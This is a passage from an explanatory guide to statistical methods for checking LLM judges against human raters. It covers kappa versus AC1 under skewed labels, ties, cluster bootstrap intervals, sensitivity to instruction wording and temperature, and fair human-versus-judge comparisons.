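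### When nearly every reply passes

The two sets of 100 replies illustrate what statisticians call the kappa paradox. The raters agree on 90 replies in both sets, yet kappa is .80 in one and .44 in the other, only because good replies are more common in the latter. Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect in kappa.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient called AC1, which has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement differently. For two labels, chance agreement is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the two appraisers' pass rates. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that this can never exceed .5. For the mostly good replies it is 2 × .9 × .1 = .18, so AC1 is (.90 − .18)/(1 − .18) = .88. For the balanced set it is .50, so AC1 is .80, the same as kappa. If agreement stays at .90 as good replies become more common, AC1 rises while kappa falls.

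Supporters of AC1 can point to cases where chance correction gives absurd results. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six judges whether a chatbot had refused to give advice in regulated fields such as finance, then checked whether each judge gave the same answer after the text was translated. Two of the judges did so 99.89% of the time, yet their alpha was .00. A third did so every time and used only one label, which left alpha undefined because the formula then divides zero by zero. *Whose Safety?* (2026) had the same problem with kappa on a set of papers that all had the same label by design, and reported percent agreement and AC1 instead.

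Several evaluations therefore use or recommend Gwet's coefficients for skewed labels. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) used AC1 as its main measure because relevant documents are rare in search results, and Pradhan and colleagues recommend AC2, together with rank correlations. Another reason to use AC1 is that in simulations it often varies less from sample to sample than kappa does, according to *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026).

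The case for kappa is that, unlike AC1, it measures whether the appraisers can pick out the same rare items. In the set of mostly good replies, at least one appraiser failed 15 replies, and both failed only 5 of those. If the team is looking for bad replies, the kappa of .44 describes this better than the AC1 of .88. *Multi-Label Agreement* reports a similar objection from the statisticians Vach and Gerke, who argue that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model rather than improving the estimate of the same quantity.

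The objection is stronger in an extreme case imagined by Rao and Callison-Burch, where 10% of items meet a criterion and the judge always answers "no". The judge agrees with the human on 90% of items, and its kappa is 0. Its AC1 would be .89, even though it cannot recognise the items that meet the criterion.

In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026), two people checked whether 200 pairs of answers were equivalent. The paper left out kappa because the labels were skewed, and reported 92% agreement and an AC1 of .918. Of the 184 pairs the two people agreed on, 183 were pairs they both called equivalent. They agreed on only one of the other 17 pairs in the sample. With two labels, those counts put kappa at about .10 or lower. The ratings are good evidence that most pairs were equivalent, but very weak evidence that the two people could identify the exceptions.

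Neither coefficient is wrong, so both are worth reporting, along with the counts. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* does this for one question that annotators answered "yes" only 11.8% of the time, where kappa was .411 and AC1 was .846. Those two values imply that the annotators agreed about 88% of the time. For the retailer, the most useful figure may be a simpler one, the share of replies failed by the human that the judge also fails. Among the mostly good replies, that share is half, but the human failed only ten of them, so the estimate is very uncertain. The best remedy is to add more bad replies to the team's separate set of difficult ones.

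### Ties, abstentions and pooled criteria

Many judges may also answer "tie" or "cannot assess". Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on model judging and found that they rarely explained how they handled such answers, even though the choice changes what the coefficient measures. One of their invented examples has 100 items and three possible verdicts: met, not met and cannot assess. The same table gives three results:

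| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the item if either appraiser abstains | .71 | .42 |
| Count it as "not met" | .70 | .39 |
| Keep it as a third verdict | .60 | .37 |

The first row covers only 70 of the 100 items, which are probably the easier ones, so a report that excludes abstentions should also give the share of items that remain.

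Pooling several criteria causes a similar ambiguity. In another of their examples, appraisers agree well on a common, easy criterion (kappa .9) and badly on a rare, hard one (.2). Putting all the verdicts in one table gives a kappa of about .85, while averaging the two kappas gives .55. If the retailer asks about correctness, relevance and politeness separately, it should report a separate coefficient for each.

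### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

How ties are treated matters for one of the largest studies of judge agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models, including leading models available in April 2026. The judges compared pairs of answers from three benchmarks: MT-Bench, which records human preferences; JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct; and RewardBench, where one answer was marked as better in advance.

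On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human choice 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only .38 to .51. Each judge's kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points below its raw agreement. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate. They attribute the size of the gap to MT-Bench's balanced labels, which they say raise chance agreement.

That explanation is backwards, because balanced labels lower chance agreement. With two balanced labels, agreement of .85 gives a kappa of .70, and with three it gives .78. For agreement of .85 to give the kappa of .48 that Norman and colleagues quote, chance agreement would have to be about .71, which requires one label to be much more common than the others.

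A better explanation is that the two figures cover different items. Norman and colleagues calculate raw agreement only on comparisons where the human chose a winner. In their appendix, they list MT-Bench's labels as A, B and tie, and mention leaving out ties only for raw agreement. They don't explicitly say that kappa includes ties, but this is the natural reading, and the original MT-Bench results fit it. GPT-4's 85% agreement with people fell to 66% when Zheng and colleagues counted ties. If chance agreement is one third, 66% corresponds to a kappa of .49, almost exactly what Norman and colleagues report for current judges.

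The other two benchmarks offer a further check. With two balanced labels, the gap between agreement and kappa should equal the share of disagreements. Averaging over the 21 judges gives the following figures:

| Benchmark | Tie among the human labels | Raw agreement | Expected gap, in points | Reported gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | yes | .83 | 17 | 39 |
| JudgeBench | no | .79 | 21 | 24 |
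| RewardBench | no | .91 | 9 | 10 |

The reported gap is close to the expected one except on MT-Bench, the benchmark with ties. There, correcting for chance accounts for perhaps 17 of the 39 points, and putting the ties back probably accounts for most of the rest. Norman and colleagues are right to recommend reporting kappa, but most of their headline gap comes from something other than the correction for chance.

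With RewardBench's standard software, kappa is 0 for every judge, however accurate, because the better answer always appears first and the correct label is therefore "A" for every item. Norman and colleagues avoided this by randomising the order of the answers.

Repeating the same request does not reveal whether a judge's verdict depends on the order of the answers or the wording of the prompt. Seventeen of the judges graded each pair three to five times in both orders. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was the most repeatable, with an alpha of .992 across repeats on MT-Bench. But when the two answers were swapped, it changed its verdict on 19% of pairs on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost as repeatable (.988) and changed 12% and 22% of its verdicts.

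These two judges also had the highest position bias scores, .192 and .125, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest at .002. Norman and colleagues define the score as the distance between the first answer's share of wins and one half. The two high scores are hard to reconcile with the other results, because if there are no ties, changing 19% of verdicts can move that share by at most .095. The percentage of verdicts that changed is therefore safer evidence than the position bias scores.

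The ranking of judges also depended heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench and the twentieth on JudgeBench. Kappas on MT-Bench were so close together that small differences moved a judge several places. The benchmarks also test different skills, since MT-Bench measures agreement with people's preferences and JudgeBench measures whether a judge recognises the correct answer. A judge's rank on one public benchmark is therefore a poor basis for choosing it for a team's own task.

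### What counts as high enough

Reports often compare their coefficients with a customary threshold. *MÖVE* describes an alpha above .67 as conventionally acceptable and above .80 as good. For kappa, many papers use Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, on which .41 to .60 is "moderate", .61 to .80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". For the ICC, James reports that values above .75 often count as strong.

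These thresholds are conventions, and little evidence supports them. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged their divisions were arbitrary. The labels also mean little on their own. In the worked example, ten disagreements in 100 replies count as "moderate" agreement if most replies are good (kappa .44) and "substantial" if half are (.80). Switching to AC1 for the mostly good replies would raise the label to "almost perfect" (.88), although *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against reading AC1 on this scale.

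Thresholds also suggest more precision than the data have. In *MÖVE*, judges' agreement on the factual correctness of answers to questions was .679, just above the threshold. With 200 answers, a slightly different sample could easily have put it below.

A better test is whether the agreement is good enough for the decision. Among the mostly good replies, the judge and the human both pass 90%, so the judge would give the retailer's managers the right pass rate despite a kappa of .44. If the company used the same judge to stop bad replies from reaching customers, half of the replies that the human fails would get through. (Whether a judge agrees with people as well as they agree with one another is a separate comparison.)

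### Intervals for related items

A coefficient calculated from 100 replies would be different with another 100. The bootstrap estimates this uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data already collected. *Whose Safety?*, for example, drew 2,000 samples to put intervals around the agreement between two models that labelled research papers.

The usual version treats every reply as independent, but the retailer's replies may not be. Several customers may have asked the same question about returns, and a judge that misunderstands the returns policy will get all of those replies wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that ignoring such clusters makes an interval too narrow. The team should resample whole clusters:

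1. Put related replies into groups, such as all replies about the same policy.
2. Draw as many groups as there are in the data, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Keep all the replies in each drawn group, with all their ratings, and calculate kappa.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Suppose the 100 mostly good replies come from 20 groups of five, and each appraiser gives all five replies in a group the same verdict. Both pass 17 groups, both fail one, and they split on the other two, one in each direction. The counts are still 85, 5, 5 and 5, so kappa is still .44. The interval for kappa is roughly .1 to .7 when the replies are treated as independent, but widens to −.11 to 1.00 when the groups are resampled.

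The second interval is wide because the estimate depends on three groups. About a third of the samples leave out the only group that both appraisers failed, and kappa is then zero or negative. About one in twelve includes that group but neither of the two they disagreed on, so kappa is 1. Another 4% contain only passes, so kappa is undefined and the interval excludes them. Real clusters are seldom this uniform, so the true uncertainty usually lies between the two intervals, but a hundred clustered replies can still contain far less information than a hundred independent ones.

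To compare two judges, the team should calculate both kappas on each resample and use the differences between them to form an interval. Checking whether two separate intervals overlap is a poor substitute, because both judges graded the same replies and an unusually easy sample raises both kappas together. Both methods account only for which replies were sampled, so a different human rater or a reworded instruction could move the result outside the interval.

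## Measuring how much the wording of the instruction changes the verdict

To find out how much the wording matters, the retailer's team could give judge X both versions of the instruction and count the verdicts that change. But X may also change some verdicts when it receives the same version twice, so the team needs to know how often this happens. Suppose 12% of verdicts change after rewording. The wording explains all of that change if no verdicts change on a repeat, but very little of it if 10% do.

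### How often a judge disagrees with itself

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each with identical prompts and settings. One task was to label news summaries as consistent or inconsistent with the original article. Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs was .33 for Llama 3.1 70B, .63 for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and .79 for Qwen3-32B. On MT-Bench comparisons, alpha was lower for all three models (.27, .51 and .56). Even Qwen, the steadiest, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of the comparisons. Norman and colleagues measured values of up to .99 on the same benchmark, so the amount of noise depends heavily on the model and its settings.

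Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated each judgment far more often. Two small OpenAI models, both now old, compared 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority verdict for that pair. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, because most of the noise came from a few close comparisons. Each judge went against its majority verdict more than 20% of the time on eight of the 29 pairs. Yagubyan also randomised which answer came first in each trial, so some of these changes may reflect a preference for the answer in a particular position.

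A majority vote over 11 trials matched the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time on average. For the 15 least stable pairs, reaching 90% agreement took 15 trials.

### What temperature zero does

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always pick its most probable next word. In Yagubyan's study, this cut the share of minority verdicts to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. The remaining disagreement probably arose because the provider's servers introduce small numerical differences between requests.

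However, a judge can give the same verdict on a reply every time even when it assigns similar probabilities to accepting and rejecting it. Suppose X assigns a 60% probability to accepting a borderline reply under version 1 and a 40% probability under version 2. At temperature zero, it always accepts the reply under version 1 and always rejects it under version 2.

| Chance that two verdicts match | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
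|---|---|---|
| Same wording twice | .52 | 1 |
| Two different wordings | .48 | 0 |

X leans the same way in both columns. The reply is borderline, which repeated runs reveal at temperature 1 but not at temperature zero, where the wording determines the verdict.

Turning off random sampling didn't make Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges more accurate either. On the news summaries, Qwen's accuracy was 79.2% without sampling, 79.4% on average for a single run with sampling, and 80.6% when they took the majority of three runs. The other two models showed the same pattern. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off sampling hurts performance, but the loss compared with a single run was no larger than the normal variation between runs, and the gain from voting is clearer.

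### Subtracting the noise

Repeated votes can help separate the effect of wording from noise. Yagubyan had both judges compare each of ten pairs 20 times under each of two prompts. The majority verdict differed between prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and pair. Noise alone would produce about one such change, since a 20-trial majority matched the 50-trial verdict about 97% of the time. But the sample is small, and the second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so more than the wording changed.

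*JudgeSense*, a benchmark by Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), tests the same question on a larger scale. It has 880 items in four tasks, and they ran it on 25 judges from eight vendors, nearly all at temperature zero. Each task has five wordings of its instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Each item comes with two of the five, and the judge receives each of them twice. The score for a judge on a task is

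score = agreement between wordings − agreement between repeats

A negative score means that rewording the instruction costs more agreement than simply repeating it. These are the averages over judges:

| Task | Possible verdicts | Items | Judges counted | Average score | Loss above .02, with judges grouped by vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 250 | 19 | −.181 | yes |
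| Truth of a statement | yes or no | 250 | 24 | −.057 | yes |
| Better chatbot answer | A or B | 130 | 20 | −.045 | not established |
| More relevant search result | A or B | 250 | 24 | −.034 | not established |

A judge's expected score in the last column is below zero if two wordings make any difference to its probabilities, so a negative score alone proves little. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore tested whether the loss exceeded .02, which they considered the smallest loss that matters in practice. They chose this threshold after seeing the first judge's results.

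All four tasks pass the significance test if the 25 judges count as independent evidence. But seven of the judges are Qwen models from Alibaba, and models from one vendor share training data and methods, so they may react to a rewording in the same way. Grouping the judges by vendor makes the standard errors about 1.4 to 1.6 times larger, and only coherence and truth still pass. The chatbot task narrowly misses, with a p-value of .04 that rises to about .08 after correcting for four tests. Wording may still matter on the two tasks that fail, because more than half of the individual results there came from samples too small to detect an effect of the size they showed.

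The large loss on coherence comes mostly from the scale. With five possible scores, a judge's answer can change in more ways, and most of the changes were by a single point. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the scores into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell from .181 to .074, about 1.3 times the loss on truth (.057). The retailer asks for one of two verdicts, so .057 is a better guide to its likely loss than .181.

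The loss also depended on the judge. On coherence, it ranged from .062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to .332 for Llama 3.1 8B, and larger Qwen 3 models weren't consistently steadier than smaller ones. The benchmark omits OpenAI models, and no independent experts confirmed that the wordings are equivalent, which Kishore's rule for admissible framings would require.

### When a noisy judge looks stable

The subtraction can mislead when a judge is noisy. Consider these two invented results:

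| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between repeats | .96 | .75 |
| Agreement between wordings | .90 | .73 |
| Score | −.06 | −.02 |

Y has the better score, yet it gives different verdicts under the two wordings on 27% of replies, compared with 10% for X.

The algebra shows why. Let p be the chance that a judge accepts a reply under the first wording and q the chance under the second. Two verdicts under different wordings match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Two verdicts under the same wording match with probability p² + (1 − p)² or q² + (1 − q)². Subtracting the average of these last two from the first gives

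expected score = −(p − q)²

Because the change is squared, moving a reply's chance of acceptance from 60% to 40% lowers the score by only .04, while moving it from 100% to 0% lowers it by 1. A noisy judge's probabilities also tend to lie nearer the middle, where they have less room to move. An average score of −.057 could mean that 5.7% of verdicts reverse completely, or that every reply's chance of acceptance shifts by 24 percentage points.

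The problem also occurs with real judges. On coherence, one copy of DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed with itself on .630 of repeats and .628 of rewordings, for a score of −.002. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were .998 and .792, for a score of −.206. DeepSeek has a much better score, but Haiku's verdicts were more consistent across both repeats and rewordings.

Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret a judge's result on a task if its agreement between repeats is below .90. They adopted this rule after a pilot in which a wrong setting lowered that figure to .864 and the effect of wording disappeared. In the invented example, the team could interpret only X's result, so they would still not know how sensitive Y is to wording.

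The rule excluded 11 of 98 results, six of them on coherence. It also affects the averages, because it selects judges by a number that is part of the score. Restoring the excluded results lowers the loss on coherence from .181 to .158 and raises the loss on search results from .034 to .039, but doesn't change the conclusions. A team that uses the score should publish both agreement figures with it.

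The software around a judge can also distort the score. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Haiku again through an agent harness, a program that sent it items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature. On coherence, agreement between repeats fell from .998 to .684 and agreement between wordings from .792 to .560. The measured loss from rewording, which is the difference between the two, shrank from .206 to .124 even though Haiku had become less consistent. The retailer should therefore test its judges in the same software it will use for the real evaluation.

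### Why the first version of JudgeSense failed

The current benchmark replaces a version from April 2026, whose faults are easy to repeat. One of its wordings asked whether a response contained factual errors, so "yes" meant the opposite of what it meant under the other four. A judge that answered both this wording and another one correctly counted as contradicting itself. All nine judges had agreement of about .63 on this task, which suggests a fault in the test because the models were very different. Bellibatlu noticed the reversal at the time but kept the wording as a realistic example of how researchers rephrase prompts.

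A language model had also checked whether the two wordings in each pair were equivalent. It accepted 119 of the 125 pairs for this task, so it must have accepted most of the reversed pairs. A team that uses a model to check its own framings could miss the same mistake.

In the first version, the correct answer always came first in the two tasks that compared answers. Eight of the nine judges chose "A" every time, so they got a perfect score without showing that they could tell which answer was correct. The current version shows every pair in both orders. The first version's score also didn't use repeats, so it counted noise as sensitivity to wording.

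Bellibatlu and colleagues have withdrawn another early claim, that the task matters more than the choice of judge. They based it on three judges from one vendor, and with 25 judges, the task and the choice of judge mattered about equally.

They made new mistakes while rebuilding the benchmark. At one point, the pair of wordings assigned to an item revealed the correct answer, because the wording pairs and the correct answers alternated in the same pattern. They found such faults by calculating the score a judge could get without understanding the items, for example by always answering "A" or always choosing the longer response. Any team can run this check on its own items before paying for judgments.

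### Whether stability improves decisions

The team cares about wording because it wants good decisions, but a judge whose verdicts change less with the wording may not make better ones. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied how this steadiness relates to decision quality, using more than a million judgments from six judges.

The usual way to measure the effect of wording is to see how much the mix of verdicts varies from one wording to another. With few repeats, this mix varies by chance even if the wording has no effect. In a test that sent a judge exactly the same text under different labels, the usual calculation, with two calls per label, gave an effect of .041. A corrected version, which compares only separate calls with one another, gave −.005, close to the true value of zero. In another test, the usual calculation made Qwen3.6 look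 more sensitive to wording than Gemma 3 (.025 against .019), while the corrected one reversed the order (.005 against .018).

Feng and colleagues then lowered the temperature from 1 to 0 for Qwen3.6-27B, which compared answers to 40 questions under 48 wordings, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. The chance that two identical requests would produce different verdicts fell from 35% to under 1%. The corrected effect of wording rose nearly fivefold, from .011 to .054, as in the example of the borderline reply. The uncorrected figure was .055 at both temperatures because the drop in noise offset the rise. Even though wording mattered more, verdicts under different wordings matched more often (71% of the time, up from 57%). Tests on new questions and new wordings confirmed that the effect of wording increased, and a Gemma 4 model showed a smaller increase.

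To see how this affected decisions, they combined four votes for each one, using two wordings with the answers in both orders. At temperature zero, Qwen often chose whichever answer came first, which split the votes two to two. These ties rose from 19% to 39% of decisions.

Lowering the temperature reduced accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when ties were left undecided and raised it by 8.0 points when a coin toss settled them. Neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the 9.8-point difference between them is. With ties left undecided, the rate of wrong decisions also fell by 12.8 points. By the point estimates, the lower temperature is then worthwhile if leaving a case undecided is less than 87% as bad as a wrong decision, but the statistical evidence is firm only below about 17%. A team that can easily pass ties to a person has more reason to lower the temperature than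 one that needs an automatic answer every time. For Gemma, the lower temperature made little difference to accuracy under either rule.

### Is prompt sensitivity an artefact of scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from rigid scoring. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks under 12 prompts each. When software scored Gemma 2 on a multiple-choice science test by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options, its accuracy ranged from .25 to .90 across the prompts, with a standard deviation of .28. When a language model instead compared Gemma 2's written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to .005.

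Model rankings also became steadier. For the four open models on that test, the average correlation between rankings under different prompts rose from .30 to .92. On a mathematics benchmark whose scoring software recognised equivalent expressions, rankings were about equally steady under both methods (.96), which supports the argument that rigid scoring causes the instability.

This argument doesn't transfer directly to framings, because Hua and colleagues reworded the prompt given to the model being tested, while the judge kept one instruction for each benchmark and also received the correct answer. Unreadable answers also can't explain the main result in *JudgeSense*, because the software could read more than 99% of every judge's answers on coherence, where rewording had the largest effect.

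Hua and colleagues' check with human annotators also leaves some sensitivity to the prompt unexplained. On 73% of the questions, the model's answers were either all correct or all incorrect across the 12 prompts. On the other 27%, correctness depended on the prompt. Average accuracy can stay almost constant if such changes cancel out.

Still, part of their argument does apply to judges. The reversed wording in the first version of *JudgeSense* produced disagreement that the judges did not cause. In the current version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −.158 on search results, but 33% of its answers were unreadable under one set of wordings and 12% under the other, so Bellibatlu and colleagues rightly do not treat that score as evidence about judgment. The rigid rule of counting a change from 4 to 5 as a full disagreement also accounts for more than half of the loss on coherence. A team that finds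 a large effect of wording should read some of the raw answers before attributing it to the judge.

### Does wording change human ratings?

People may be sensitive to wording too. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) cites decades of survey research in which questions with the same meaning got different answers. In its own test of a language model, rearranging the clauses of an instruction shifted the model's labels by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to other phrasings. Replacing words with synonyms shifted them by about 3 points, which could be due to chance.

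*Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) offers the most direct comparison, making the same kinds of changes to instructions for people and for models. Both groups gave noticeably different judgments when the set of labels or their format changed. Typing errors and reversed label order affected people less than models. But changing the set of labels changes the scale as well as the wording, so this result doesn't show how people react to a change in framing alone.

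Other experiments also change more than the wording. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), people labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language under one of five versions of the task, assigned at random. In one version, they gave both labels on a single screen, while in another they labelled all the tweets for hate speech and then went through them again for offensive language.

There is fairly good evidence that presentation affects human ratings, but little evidence about rewordings that preserve the meaning and the scale, and most of what exists comes from surveys rather than grading. A human version of the *JudgeSense* score would be hard to obtain, because a person who grades the same reply four times will probably remember it. It would still be wrong to assume that people are unaffected by such rewordings. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) warns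 researchers against idealising how people respond to instructions without testing it.

The retailer can't run such a test with only Ana and Ben, because differences between them could hide the effect of the wording. The team would need more raters, perhaps ten for each version, assigned at random. It could then compare the two groups' pass rates on the same replies.

The human ratings the team already has can help explain why a judge's verdicts change. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), the same model's labels generally differed more between prompts on texts that had also divided human coders, although the pattern varied between models. If judge X's verdicts change mostly on replies that Ana and Ben disagree about, those replies are probably borderline or the criteria unclear. If the verdicts change on replies that both raters find easy, the team has more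 reason to suspect the judge or the prompt.

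## Comparing a judge with human raters fairly

Researchers often defend a judge by reporting that it agrees with people as well as people agree with one another. This seems a sensible standard because no judge can agree with everyone when people disagree, but the two figures may come from different comparisons. Researchers usually compare the judge with the majority, mean or median of several people's ratings of an item, while they compare each person with one other person. Pooling ratings cancels some individual mistakes, so the pooled rating is easier to agree with than a single person's.

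Suppose the retailer's team hires three people to grade replies, half of which are acceptable. Each person is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability .8 × .8 + .2 × .2 = .68. The majority is right more often than any one person, with probability .8³ + 3 × .8² × .2 = .896. A judge that is also right 80% of the time agrees with the majority with probability .8 × .896 + .2 × .104 = .74.

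| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One person with another | .68 |
| Judge that is right 80% of the time, with the majority | .74 |
| Fourth person who is right 80% of the time, with the majority | .74 |
| Judge that is right 73% of the time, with the majority | .68 |

The judge seems more accurate than the human raters, although it is only as accurate as they are. A judge that is right only 73% of the time would seem to match them. The distortion is smaller if the raters tend to make the same mistakes, because pooling their ratings then cancels fewer errors.

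### Matching the comparison

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on three software-engineering benchmarks. Three people had rated each of 1,163 code summaries for adequacy of content, conciseness and fluency. Six people had rated how well 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to their changes, explained what had changed and why. Nine students had rated the readability of 124 pieces of Java code. For each benchmark, the paper used the judge that the original study had found best: GPT-4-turbo for summaries, GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability.

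They then calculated the gap between people and judge in three ways, using Krippendorff's alpha each time:

1. The raw gap is the agreement among the people minus the judge's agreement with their median rating. This is the faulty comparison.
2. The matched gap gives people the same kind of target. Hold out one person, take the median of the others' ratings, and pair it with the held-out person's rating. Do this for everyone, calculate one alpha from all the pairs, and subtract the judge's agreement with the pooled rating.
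3. The pairwise gap avoids pooling by treating the judge as an additional rater. It is the average alpha between two people minus the average alpha between the judge and one person.

A positive gap favours the people.

| Ratings | People with one another | Held-out person with the rest | Judge with pooled rating | Raw gap | Matched gap | Pairwise gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries, content | .81 | .84 | .58 | +.23 | +.26 | +.25 |
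| Java summaries, conciseness | .54 | .56 | .45 | +.09 | +.11 | +.13 |
| Java summaries, fluency | .49 | .52 | .22 | +.27 | +.30 | +.31 |
| Python summaries, content | .69 | .75 | .63 | +.06 | +.12 | +.12 |
| Python summaries, conciseness | .50 | .54 | .32 | +.18 | +.22 | +.20 |
| Python summaries, fluency | .50 | .56 | .41 | +.09 | +.15 | +.16 |
| Commit messages, what changed | .57 | .65 | .41 | +.16 | +.24 | +.17 |
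| Commit messages, why | .69 | .78 | .75 | −.05 | +.03 | +.04 |
| Readability | .23 | .40 | .28 | −.05 | +.12 | +.07 |

The judge beats human raters on readability and on why a change was made when they are compared by the raw gap. Both results reverse under the fairer comparisons, though the readability gap could be due to chance. Matching matters most for readability because a median of eight ratings removes much more noise than a median of two. The matched comparison still slightly favors the judge because its target includes one more person than the target for each held-out rater.

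Newer models did not close the gap. He and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two methods that combine several agents' ratings. None of the five beat the original judge on more than four of the nine rows. Opus 4.8 did better than GPT-4 on what had changed (.54 against .41) but worse on why (.60 against .75).

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a comparison with individual people can depend on the cut-off. In the study, 54 models and three people per item compared 1,994 answers with correct ones. The people's average kappa with one another was .801. Han and colleagues called 23 models "human-like" because their agreement with people was within one standard deviation of that average. They called another four "super-consistent" because these agreed with people more than people usually agreed with one another. They acknowledge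 that this could mean either greater reliability or an oversimplified view of the task. The labels also rest on tiny differences, since the standard deviation is estimated from only three pairs of people. One model with a kappa of .804 counted as super-consistent, while GPT-4.5, with .806, counted as human-like.

### Why disputed items favour an outsider

Evaluators often test a judge on the hardest items, which they find by looking for disagreement among the human raters. This makes the comparison with those raters unfair. Suppose the evaluators keep only the replies on which the three people who are each right 80% of the time split two to one. On each of these replies, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the raters' agreement is 33%. A coin toss would match a randomly chosen rater half the time, and a fourth person, no better than the others, would match one 56% of the time. The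 fourth person looks better only because the evaluators chose the replies on which the original three disagreed.

Matching the target doesn't solve this, because the held-out person's rating still helped to decide which items count as disputed. He and colleagues found an example in the 23 Java and 68 Python summaries whose content received three different scores. GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the pooled rating was .45 for Java and .41 for Python, while a held-out person's agreement with the other raters was about zero. With the target matched, the judge's agreement was still .43 higher than the held-out person's in both languages.

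In a human-only control, one of the three people played the judge, while the other two determined which summaries were disputed and supplied the human baseline. If the lead reflected the model's ability, a person in the same position should not have it. But the person led by .48 in Java and .39 in Python, more than GPT-4-turbo's leads of .26 and .30 on the same summaries against the same two people.

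With six raters, He and colleagues could also use a split-panel control, in which three people's ratings determined which commit messages were disputed and the other three people's ratings were compared with the judge's. They averaged the results over all 20 ways of choosing the first three. On the 200 messages with the most disagreement about how well they explained the reason for the change, the gap in GPT-4's favour shrank from .24 in the raw comparison to .06 in the matched comparison and .03 with the split panel. GPT-4 kept a small but statistically significant lead of .07 in the pairwise comparison, but selection may explain that lead too, because the same people were used to select the messages and set the baseline.

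Selecting items on which everyone agrees has the opposite effect. People's agreement is then 1.00 by definition, so any judge that makes a mistake looks worse than the people. When He and colleagues let only the other five raters decide which commit messages were clear, the held-out person's agreement fell to .93 on what had changed and .76 on why, but GPT-4 was still significantly worse. On readability, the same check reduced Mistral Large's shortfall on clear items from .27 to .13, and the shortfall was no longer significant.

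For comparing many judges, He and colleagues propose a single score that gives disputed items less weight. An item's weight is the average distance between a random score and the people's scores, minus the average distance between the people's own scores, or zero if the result is negative. They illustrate it with three items on a scale from 1 to 5, where the random scorer uses every score equally often:

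| People's scores | Distance between people | Distance of random score | Weight | Judge's score | Distance of judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | .67 | 1.33 | .67 | 4 | .33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | any | not used |

The judge's weighted improvement over random scoring is 2 × (2 − 1) + .67 × (1.33 − .33) = 2.67. The people's improvement is 2 × (2 − 0) + .67 × (1.33 − .67) = 4.44. The judge therefore scores 2.67/4.44 = .60, where 0 means no better than random and 1 means as close to people as they are to one another. On the item with scores of 4, 4 and 3, the judge is closer to the people than they are to each other simply because it gave the most common score, so a score above 1 doesn't prove that the judge has better judgment. The score is also a the limited guide to disputed items, because the most disputed half of the commit messages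 supply only 17% of the weight in the ratings of why.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

A fair gap still leaves the team to decide how large a gap is acceptable. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this into a statistical test. It needs at least three people and, in their estimate, 50 to 100 items. It works as follows:

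1. Leave out one person, say Ana.
2. On each item, measure how well Ana's rating agrees with those of the remaining people, and how well the judge's does.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as Ana, and the share on which Ana does at least as well as the judge. Ties count in both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is greater than Ana's share minus a margin, ε. The null hypothesis is that it isn't.
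5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests.
6. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of people for whom the test rejects the null hypothesis. The judge passes if this is at least .5.

The margin accounts for a judge costing less than a human rater. Calderon and colleagues set it at .2 when the raters are experts, .15 for skilled annotators and .1 for crowd workers.

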